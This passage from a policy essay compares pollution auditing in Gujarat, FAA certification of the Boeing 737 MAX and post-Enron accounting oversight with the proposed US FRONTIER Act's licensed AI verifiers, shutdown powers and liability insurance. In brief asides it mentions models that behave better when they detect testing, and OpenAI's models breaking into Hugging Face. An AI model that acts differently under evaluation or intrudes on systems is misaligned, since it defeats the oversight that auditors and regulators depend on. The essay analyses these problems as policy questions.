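Another trial gave the regulator far more data. Factories in Surat installed devices that continuously measured particulates in their chimneys, and one group sent the readings straight to the regulator. In *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India*, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020) could not detect any effect on emissions. The trial was fairly small, and 40 percent of the comparison plants had also installed the devices, which might have hidden an effect. The researchers also pointed out that the regulator could not punish a plant based on the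 new data and still needed an inspector to take a sample by hand.

The regulator then used the same kind of device to run a market. It required 162 of 317 plants to hold a permit for every kilogram of particulates they emitted, and let them trade permits. Two plants held too few permits in the first period and had to pay twice the maximum permit price for each excess kilogram. After that, almost every plant complied. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* that emissions fell by 20 to 30 percent compared with plants that had the devices but stayed under the old rules. The regulator also tightened the overall cap during the market, so enforcement does not explain the whole difference. Still, the devices seem to have achieved little until factories had to pay for high readings.

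California's frontier AI law may have the same problem. If a developer's confidential summary of the risks from internal use is alarming but doesn't reveal a violation, the state has no grounds for a fine.

### How Boeing employees came to certify Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an aircraft before airlines can fly it. It has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it has long delegated some of the work to people at the manufacturers. The FAA used to appoint these people individually, and they reported to it. Under a system introduced in 2005, it can authorize a whole unit inside a company, and the company manages the unit. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw it. The unit's members acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid and promoted them.

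Delegation has serious arguments in its favor. A manufacturer's engineers know the design best, and a government that tried to duplicate their work would need thousands more specialists. Flying also became very safe while the FAA relied on delegates. No passenger died in an accident on a US airline between February 2009 and April 2018.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single external sensor. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots, who had never heard of MCAS, tried to pull up.

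Information that should have alarmed the FAA did not reach the right people there. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Boeing also did not tell the FAA that one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds.

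The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* (2021) that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The company also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training, though a jury later acquitted the one prosecutors charged.

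### Two crashes of an aircraft that had passed

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157 more.

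Indonesian investigators found nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. They included the design of MCAS and its absence from the manuals, but also a badly calibrated sensor, poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. Ethiopian investigators blamed the other crash on MCAS. American and French investigators agreed about its role but thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew.

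*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the report's five main factors, meaning that the FAA's delegates worked for Boeing. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but the inspector general, whose job is nonpartisan, had many of the same concerns about the FAA.

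The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so the 737 MAX might have passed a compliance audit. But the process itself was inadequate, partly because the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology added to an old design.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's unit and assign them advisers from its own staff. A supervisor who interferes with unit members' work can face a civil penalty. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS even if the FAA doesn't ask for it. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions about the most critical features.

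These rules make it harder to hide a dangerous system, but they depend on the FAA having staff who can understand what it is told. Two months after the act passed, the inspector general still thought it was unclear whether the FAA could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit. The inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. A later audit found weaknesses in how the FAA oversaw Boeing's factories, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth.

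### The overseer created after Enron

American accounting had a similar problem. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed in late 2001 after hiding large debts from investors, and Andersen staff shredded documents about Enron. A conviction for obstructing justice ended Andersen's auditing business in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but the firm did not recover.

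Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides who may audit these companies, inspects samples of the auditors' work and can fine them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, appoints the board's members and approves its budget. The act also stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring auditors.

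Companies still pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Even the re-checks proved vulnerable. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million, partly because senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and used them to improve the files for those audits. The colleges in Gujarat avoided this problem by arriving unannounced.

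### Which rules would work for AI

AI auditors paid by the developers they audit would have almost the same conflict of interest. It may even be stronger, because an auditor who offends one of the five best-known American developers could lose a fifth of the market. Duflo and colleagues accept that large audit firms' concern for their reputations can make them more honest, but think recent American history shows that reputation is not enough without oversight.

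The payment scheme is the easiest part of Gujarat's reform to copy. A law could charge developers a levy and pay auditors a fixed fee from the fund, so that developers could not reward a lenient report. The fee would have to cover the staff and computing power that a thorough assessment needs. As in Gujarat, a price below the cost of the work would suggest that the auditor had not done it. The same test applies to the private verifiers that the FRONTIER Act would license.

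Random assignment is harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and any of them could measure smoke. Very few organisations can assess a frontier model, and each would need months to learn a developer's systems. Developers also have good reason to refuse an auditor with ties to a competitor. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. An AI auditor could be drawn at random from a short list of qualified candidates and serve a fixed term of several years that the developer cannot extend. The developer could object to the choice over a specific conflict of interest. Officials should not control the draw either, or an administration could send the harshest auditor to a company it disliked.

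Re-checks would work well for simple tests. The imaginary model refused 992 of 1,000 requests for help breaking into a hospital's computers, and a second team could put the same requests to a saved copy of it. If its true refusal rate is 99.2 percent, chance will rarely move the count by more than about eight, so a second score of 950 would mean somebody had made a mistake, changed the model or lied.

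Unlike factory emissions, AI risk has no agreed unit or legal limit, so a second measurement cannot settle whether the overall risk of catastrophe is low. The dishonest auditors in Gujarat misreported something that anyone with the right equipment could measure, but even an honest AI auditor can be wrong, especially if the model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. A bonus for accuracy would then reward auditors for agreeing with whoever re-checked their work, and might discourage them from reporting an unusual danger. Somebody also has to decide how much AI risk is too much, and private auditors have no mandate to make that political decision.

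Boeing's situation was closer to an AI developer's in some ways. The technology was new, most of the experts worked for the company, managers were in a hurry and disasters were too rare to provide regular feedback. MCAS also changed after the FAA first considered it, as an AI model can when its developer retrains it or connects it to new tools. An AI law could borrow the duty to disclose safety-critical changes, so that auditors don't have to guess what to ask.

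The FAA, though, had detailed safety standards, decades of accident data and the power to ground an aircraft, and it still missed the flaw. A strong public regulator for AI would need engineers as well as legal powers. Even after the reform, the FAA was struggling with limited engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). The FAA had also been slow to ground the MAX. China did so the day after the second crash and the European Union a day later, while the FAA waited until March 13, when most of the world had already acted.

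## The FRONTIER Act: private verifiers licensed by the government

The Federal Aviation Administration never had enough engineers to check all of Boeing's work, and a public regulator for AI would probably have the same problem. The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill from July, is meant to avoid this problem. The government would license private organisations, which the bill calls independent verification organizations (IVOs), to judge whether the largest developers are safe enough. It would take the licence away from any IVO that judged badly.

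### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, call the underlying idea "regulatory markets". For self-driving cars, for example, the government would set a maximum rate of serious crashes, license private regulators whose methods seemed likely to keep crashes below it, and require every car maker to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. Officials would not have to understand the cars' software, because they could count crashes and revoke the license of any regulator whose clients had too many.

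AI catastrophes are much harder to count, since there may not be any for years. Until the first one, a lax verifier and a careful one would have the same record. The government would have to judge them by their methods instead, which requires the kind of expertise it was hoping the verifiers would provide.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. A developer certified by a private body would get protection from lawsuits over what customers did with its models. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification to lawmakers, argues that legislators will never write perfect rules for a technology that moves this fast, but that they can license competing verifiers and revoke the licence of any whose work "does not hold up in the field".

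The FRONTIER Act borrows from all of these, but it is compulsory for the biggest developers and gives legal protection to the verifiers rather than to the companies they assess. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the lead Democrat on the bill, argues that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same technology as the labs.

### From the June draft to H.R. 9925

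The lead Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, says Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that she agreed partly because of the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have made developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would have overseen the system with $300 million over three years. The draft would also have protected whistleblowers. Its audit and transparency rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

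Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split up the draft because a single bill that broad would have gone through as many as eight House committees. The rules for frontier models went into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The act has no expiry date, no whistleblower protections and no money for running the new system beyond a registration fee, though companion bills could supply some of what is missing. It gives a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the supervisory role that the draft gave to CAISI.

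### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the one below. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
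| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published safety framework; yearly compliance audit; regular summaries of risk from internal use; registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The middle tier covers some companies that the state laws don't. A start-up that has spent $2 billion on AI and earned $60 million is a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, whereas California, New York and Illinois require more than $500 million in annual revenue. But every tier above the lowest requires some revenue. A company that spent $30 billion on a model, used it only internally and sold nothing would need neither a safety framework nor an IVO, even though an IVO has to assess internal use.

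The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in training efficiency, which is odd, because more efficient training is a reason to lower the computing threshold. If developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the law to them.

### One check on compliance, another on adequacy

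Every large developer would hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its safety framework. As in Illinois, the developer would pick the auditor, and the auditor would need no licence. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The auditor could see unredacted records and question staff, but the developer could require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises without taking notes.

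For the very large developers, an IVO would also judge whether the framework was good enough. For the imaginary developer with the 99 percent rule on hospital break-ins, the compliance auditor would confirm that the model scored 99.2 percent before release. The IVO would judge whether the rule was strict enough and examine the company's other defences. No American law yet requires a judgment on whether a framework is good enough.

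The developer must give its IVO unredacted documents and access to staff and systems. It may impose security rules if they are narrowly tailored, and the IVO must describe any significant limits in its report. The IVO reports at least every six months, more often if it sees fit, and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. A developer could not stop one of these reviews, as Anthropic could have stopped METR's October review. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must also report that within seven days.

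The bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so an IVO would not assess what the Pentagon might lawfully do with a model. But people may disagree about whether a use is lawful, as they would after a disputed election.

### Getting a licence and losing it

An organisation that wants to be an IVO submits a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan must cover its tests and methods, how it will keep them current, how it will decide what a developer must fix, and what qualifications its staff and subcontractors have. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models the applicant assesses meet the legal standard.

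Probably nobody could satisfy that last condition in 2026 if it were read literally. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk, and no accepted method would do much better. The Under Secretary would have to interpret the condition loosely or license no one. The independence test could also be a problem, because METR takes free computing credits from the labs. The Under Secretary would have to decide in the rules whether a licensed verifier may do that.

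The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if the IVO's plan turns out to be misleading, if the IVO departs from it in a way that seriously impairs its work, if it loses its independence or if its methods become obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if models it has verified fail to meet the standard, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This last ground comes directly from the theory of regulatory markets.

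This gives the verifier a reason to report problems, because a written warning protects its licence. It may also lead to too many warnings. An overcautious IVO could recommend forty fixes in every report, and the developer would have trouble identifying the four that mattered. But the IVO also has a commercial reason to criticise less, since a client that receives forty criticisms may hire a different verifier next year.

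The bill protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The definition of wilful misconduct comes from the federal law that shields makers of pandemic vaccines and drugs, and an IVO that followed the rules cannot be guilty of it. A hospital chain that lost $2 billion to a cyberattack could recover nothing from an IVO that had carelessly approved the model involved, because the chain's loss was only financial.

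The case for this protection is that few organisations would take the job without it. A nonprofit with $70 million could not pay for a disaster with thousands of victims, and might find no insurer willing to cover it. But an IVO that can't be sued for negligence risks only its licence, so holding it to account depends heavily on whether the Under Secretary notices poor work. The bill forbids IVOs to lie in their reports but sets no fine for it. An IVO that lies could instead lose its licence or be punished under the general law against deceiving the government.

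### Benefits that outweigh catastrophe

An IVO has to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The phrase sounds demanding, and Fathom describes the standard as adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. The definition is looser than that. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each of them is. In a simplified form, a model passes if

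expected benefit > (chance of catastrophe) × (loss if it happens)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model will bring $40 billion of benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model easily passes the standard. Now suppose the developer could cut that chance to 0.1 percent by spending $100 million on better monitoring. The expected loss would drop by $9 billion, ninety times the cost. The standard does not require the monitoring, because the model already passes without it.

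Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may leave more danger in place the more useful its model is. A better standard would also require any further precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. American negligence law often applies this test, which follows a formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947.

Estimating the probability is a bigger problem. If the chance of catastrophe in the example is 5 percent instead of 1 percent, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails, but nobody can yet measure such a chance well enough to tell the two apart. Informed people's estimates differ by far more. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. His estimate was for the technology as a whole, not one model, but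 a verifier who shared it would find it hard to approve most models. A verifier who thought the danger was one in a million would approve nearly everything, and developers could choose between the two.

With frontier models, the benefits and risks also fall on different people. The company and its customers get most of the benefit, while strangers may bear the loss. A patient who takes a risky drug, by contrast, is the person it might cure. The bill largely leaves private firms to decide how many deaths a given gain in productivity is worth, which is a political question, though the Under Secretary could narrow the range of acceptable answers by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

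Some comparison of this kind is hard to avoid. A rule against any material risk of catastrophe might ban a model that security teams need to find security holes before attackers do. A fixed limit, say one chance in a million per year, would be clearer, but an IVO could not honestly certify that it had been met. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal to date, partly because it does not write detailed technical standards into law. That is a fair reason to leave methods open, but a weaker reason to leave open how much risk is too much.

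### Thirty days after a bad report

Suppose the IVO concludes that the 99 percent rule is too weak and recommends that the developer block any account that keeps asking for help with break-ins. The bill sets the following deadlines.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary |
| 14 | The developer must have told the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendation |
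| 21 | The IVO, which has seven days from the reply, must have given its opinion on whether that is enough |
| 30 | The developer must have filed its response and the IVO's opinion with the Under Secretary, and published a summary and a redacted copy of the original report |

Suppose the developer replies on day 14 that it will study the matter, and the IVO answers on day 21 that this is inadequate. Once the developer files both documents on time, it has done everything the bill clearly requires. The bill sets no fine for declining to block the accounts. The public can read the first report but may never see this exchange, because the developer need not publish its reply or the IVO's opinion, and the bill appears to exempt both from freedom-of-information requests.

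Fines apply to procedural violations, such as refusing access or missing a deadline, and are capped at $1 million per violation per day. A developer that denied its IVO access to important records for 30 days would owe at most $30 million for that violation. Companies enter the top tier at $5 billion in revenue over three years, so for a company right at the threshold, the fine would be about 1.8 percent of an average year's revenue. For Google, it would be far less.

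Penalties for separate violations would add up, and a year of defiance could cost a company $365 million for each one. The US Attorney General can also ask a court to order compliance. State attorneys general who opt in to the system can sue too, which Trahan's office presented as a way to keep the federal government from being a single point of failure. But a state must pause its case if the US Attorney General sues over the same violation, so a federal official who wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and delay the states until it ended.

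### The power to stop a model

The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that finds such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could also act without a referral. An order could cover everything the developer does with the model or only certain uses and customers, and would normally extend to modified versions and to new models trained largely on the model's outputs. A developer that broke an order would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

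The Secretary begins with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to respond and to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. A provisional order lapses within 45 days. To keep the model off after that, the Secretary must replace it with a final order, backed by a written finding of the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

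A developer has ten days to request an expedited hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The burden of proof rightly falls on the Secretary, who must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and hand over the information behind it. However, the Secretary also decides whether that burden has been met, and may appoint the officer who conducts the hearing.

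Judges would normally become involved only after a final order. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., would hear the case, set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as it could. Its decision could be appealed to the D.C. Circuit. The district court could overturn the order if the order was unlawful, "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under that test, a judge asks whether the official considered the evidence and gave a sensible explanation, and may uphold a decision the judge would not have made. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

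Congress would receive a copy of every order and the reasons for it within three days, and a twice-yearly report on the use of the power. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. The Secretary would also have to lift an order once the developer meets its conditions or the danger has passed.

### What a hostile administration could still do

In February 2026, the president banned Anthropic's products across the government in a social media post. Anthropic would have been better off under this procedure, because officials would have had to put their grounds in writing and the order would have expired unless they justified it again. LawAI considers it a serious problem that the government now has to rely on legally doubtful powers that were not designed for frontier AI and give the company no due process.

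The IVO's reports would also help, because a Secretary who called a model an emergency shortly after a licensed verifier had approved it would have to explain to a judge why the verifier was wrong.

The protections are weaker than they look, though, partly because of how the Act defines "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass casualties or enormous damage. Such a risk can be present today even if any disaster is years away. Read literally, "imminent" adds almost nothing, and the Secretary could act against any model with dangerous abilities. Judges usually try to give every word some effect, so a court might insist on real urgency. But appeals would go to the D.C. Circuit, which read "manipulate" broadly in Anthropic's case. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring that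 the catastrophe itself be likely within a stated time.

The exception for urgency has a similar flaw. The Secretary may skip the advance notice if the danger is too imminent to allow it, but every order is already based on a claim that danger is imminent. A Secretary willing to exaggerate the danger can use the same exaggeration to avoid the hearing.

A vindictive Secretary could also stop a model for 45 days, let the order lapse and never defend it in court. Courts can't review a provisional order before a final one exists, except on certain constitutional claims. That exception covers claims that the emergency section itself, or the Secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. Whether it covers a claim like Anthropic's, that officials used a valid power to punish speech, is less clear. Judges are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims, so a developer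 might get a hearing anyway, but only after time spent arguing about jurisdiction. Judge Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. The Secretary couldn't repeat the 45-day order without materially different facts, but a well-timed delay could still make a developer miss a product launch.

Under the bill, federal officials, including the president, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency section. A president could not use the Defense Production Act or an order of their own instead. But this limit applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the official's reason. The FRONTIER Act would not have stopped Hegseth from blacklisting Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

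Officials would also gain quieter ways to apply pressure. The Under Secretary licenses every verifier. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and the post has no fixed term or protection from dismissal. If an IVO wrote a favourable report on a company the president disliked, the Under Secretary could put its licence under review. The bill itself gives the IVO no right to a hearing. General administrative law usually entitles a licence holder to notice and a chance to correct the problem, but makes an exception when public safety requires faster action. The Under Secretary could also order repeated extra assessments of a disfavoured developer. The bill lists the purposes of such assessments, including checking an earlier finding, but doesn't limit their number.

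Favouritism might be harder to detect than persecution. The verifier requirement begins one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client, so an administration that wanted no verification could keep it from ever starting by licensing nobody. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), House Democrats are already investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced decisions on chip exports. Nobody has proved that they did. The bill has conflict-of-interest rules for the verifiers, but none for the officials who license them.

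Still, the Under Secretary could not keep a model off the market by withholding a licence, because the developer doesn't need one. Even if every IVO lost its licence, the company could keep selling its models while it disputed any fines. The FRONTIER Act would therefore give the government less power over developers than a law requiring official approval for each model.

### Paying for your own judge

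Each developer would choose and pay its own IVO, the same arrangement that went wrong in Gujarat. Competition among verifiers could make matters worse. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators are meant to compete to deliver a result more cheaply, but a developer may prefer a verifier that demands less of it.

Supporters can reply that the IVO would have more to lose than the Gujarat auditors did, since it could lose its licence for lenient work, and that its reports would go straight to the government. The Under Secretary could also order a fresh assessment to reproduce a finding, as the engineering colleges did when they repeated the auditors' readings. These safeguards are useful, but only if the Under Secretary has staff who can recognise a lenient report. Even without such staff, Congress could reduce the temptation to be lenient by adding a central fund and fixed terms for verifiers.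 The bill directs the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on how independent the verifiers are, so legislators would at least learn of problems.

### Who would do the work

There may not be enough verifiers to choose from. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants the government to test models itself, argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace official review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Clearances matter most for weapons, because a verifier without access to secret information can't fully judge whether a model contains dangerous information about nuclear design.

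The bill would let an IVO subcontract specialised parts of an assessment to biologists or security testers, for example, while remaining responsible for all of it. A guaranteed market might also attract people who now have better-paid jobs at the labs. But a market with only three or four verifiers would not be very competitive, and the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke a licence if that left a developer with nobody to assess it.

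The system would also start slowly. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. If the rules took that long and the first IVO were licensed the same day, the existing very large developers would have another year to hire one, and the first report could come six months after that, about two years after enactment at the earliest. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the verifier market "will take years to set up", while the bill would displace state laws immediately. The yearly compliance audit would partly fill the gap, since it begins one year after enactment and needs no licensed firm.

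### A rule the largest companies like

OpenAI backs the bill, and Anthropic and Microsoft have floated similar ideas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warned in a September paper that Bogen co-wrote that such schemes could lead to capture and to "regulatory moats", rules that keep newcomers out. It also noted that the industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may neglect harm to civil rights.

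The thresholds remove much of the reason to worry about newcomers. Only a company that has spent $10 billion on AI and earned $5 billion needs a verifier, and it can afford one. A developer that has spent $1 billion can surely pay for a yearly compliance audit. A more serious danger is that AI companies could capture the verifiers, because an IVO would have only a handful of possible clients and would probably recruit from their staff. OpenAI's support doesn't show that the bill is weak, since a company that already lets evaluators in may want its rivals to bear the same burden. But it would be surprising if OpenAI backed a law that it expected to block its products.

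### Between advice and emergency

Fathom praised the bill on the day its sponsors introduced it, but asked for tools that would let the government press a company to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Bogen has similarly argued that outside testers in general "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

As drafted, the FRONTIER Act lets an IVO recommend a fix and lets the Secretary shut the model down if disaster looms. Neither option is much use in the hospital example, because the developer can ignore the recommendation, and a chance that attackers will reach some hospitals is probably not a risk of mass casualties. Without the power to order small corrections, officials who wanted to act would be tempted to call the problem an emergency, which could lead them to abuse the shutdown power.

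The bill may contain a partial remedy. The Under Secretary's licensing rules must include "circumstances mandating corrective action", which, read generously, might let the Under Secretary require a developer to fix what its IVO found. But the phrase could also refer to corrective action by the IVO, and ignoring a recommendation is not among the offences that carry a fine. The Under Secretary must also write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days. Depending on who holds the office, these might be a list of headings or might include real limits, such as blocking accounts that repeatedly ask for help with attacks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office calls this rulemaking authority "narrow", so a developer would probably challenge any ambitious rule.

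Lawsuits would put some pressure on developers in the meantime. California is using OpenAI's published promises against it in court, and an IVO's written warning that a company's defences were inadequate would be even better evidence. A developer's lawyers would know this when they helped draft the reply on day 14. Congress could go further by adding a fine for failing to fix a serious deficiency, payable only if the Under Secretary confirmed the IVO's finding and a court upheld it. The fine would let officials act early, and would give them much less power than the authority to order a model stopped.

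### The November redraft

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor H.R. 9925, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the separate AI bills might be recombined for a floor vote in December. The bill will expire if the current Congress does not pass it by early January, and would then have to be reintroduced.

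Trahan has already begun to rewrite the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, the new version would let stronger state laws survive and widen the duty to report incidents. Developers would also face new rules on disclosing and auditing recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build its own successors with little human involvement. The Carnegie study found much the same gap in California's law, and even a report every six months might come too late.

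Trahan's party will hold at least 259 seats in the new House, enough to pass the bill without Republican votes. It will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and President Trump could veto the bill. AP found no clear consensus in early December on which ideas would become law, though Nat Purser of AVERI, the institute that promotes audits of AI companies, saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. If a deal became law in 2027, the Trump administration would appoint the first Under Secretary and decide who could be a verifier.

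## Liability and compulsory insurance

The FRONTIER Act would rely on officials to notice when an independent verification organization (IVO) went easy on a client. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a fellow at LawAI, proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance and having insurers, rather than IVOs, assess them, because insurers lose money when their assessments are wrong.

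### Why an insurer might judge better than a paid verifier

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and could switch to an agency that gave higher ratings. Weil expects AI developers to look for lenient verifiers in the same way, and doubts that officials would have the expertise to catch those verifiers.

An insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little for a risk, and loses the client if it charges too much. Its money is at risk for as long as the policy runs, so it has a reason to keep monitoring the developer and to make cover conditional on the developer fixing problems.

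Supporters of private verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which charges manufacturers to test their electrical goods. Weil points out that fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they were paying for fire damage. Manufacturers can pay for the tests today because people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want reliable tests. But an AI company's models can harm people who aren't its customers, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI.

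Under this proposal, the government would mainly set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. Neither job requires officials to know whether a model is safe.

### Negligence, strict liability and the duty to insure

Insurers pay only if the law holds the developer liable. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warned that insurance probably won't work without liability.

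Under the ordinary rule of negligence, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that US courts ask what was reasonable, not merely what was common, so a developer that ignored a voluntary safety standard can be negligent even if its rivals ignored it too. But many legal scholars think AI systems are so opaque that carelessness will usually be too hard to prove.

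Strict liability removes the need to prove negligence. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where people must pay for the injuries they cause however careful they were. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability would greatly increase duplicate insurance, and that the people it is meant to protect could lose more from the extra cost than they gained in safety. This objection is serious for small, common injuries but weaker for a catastrophe, because few victims would have enough insurance of their own.

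Once the liability rules were settled, the insurer would review the developer's computing power, test results and deployment plans each year, perhaps with an outside evaluator's help, and then set a premium and conditions. For the imaginary model that refuses 99 percent of requests for help breaking into a hospital, the insurer might require the developer to block accounts that keep asking, which an IVO could only recommend. A much larger training run or a decision to publish the model's weights would trigger a new assessment. If attackers used the model to shut a hospital down and a court held the developer liable, the insurer would pay up to the policy limit and the developer would owe the rest.

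### What a premium can and can't do

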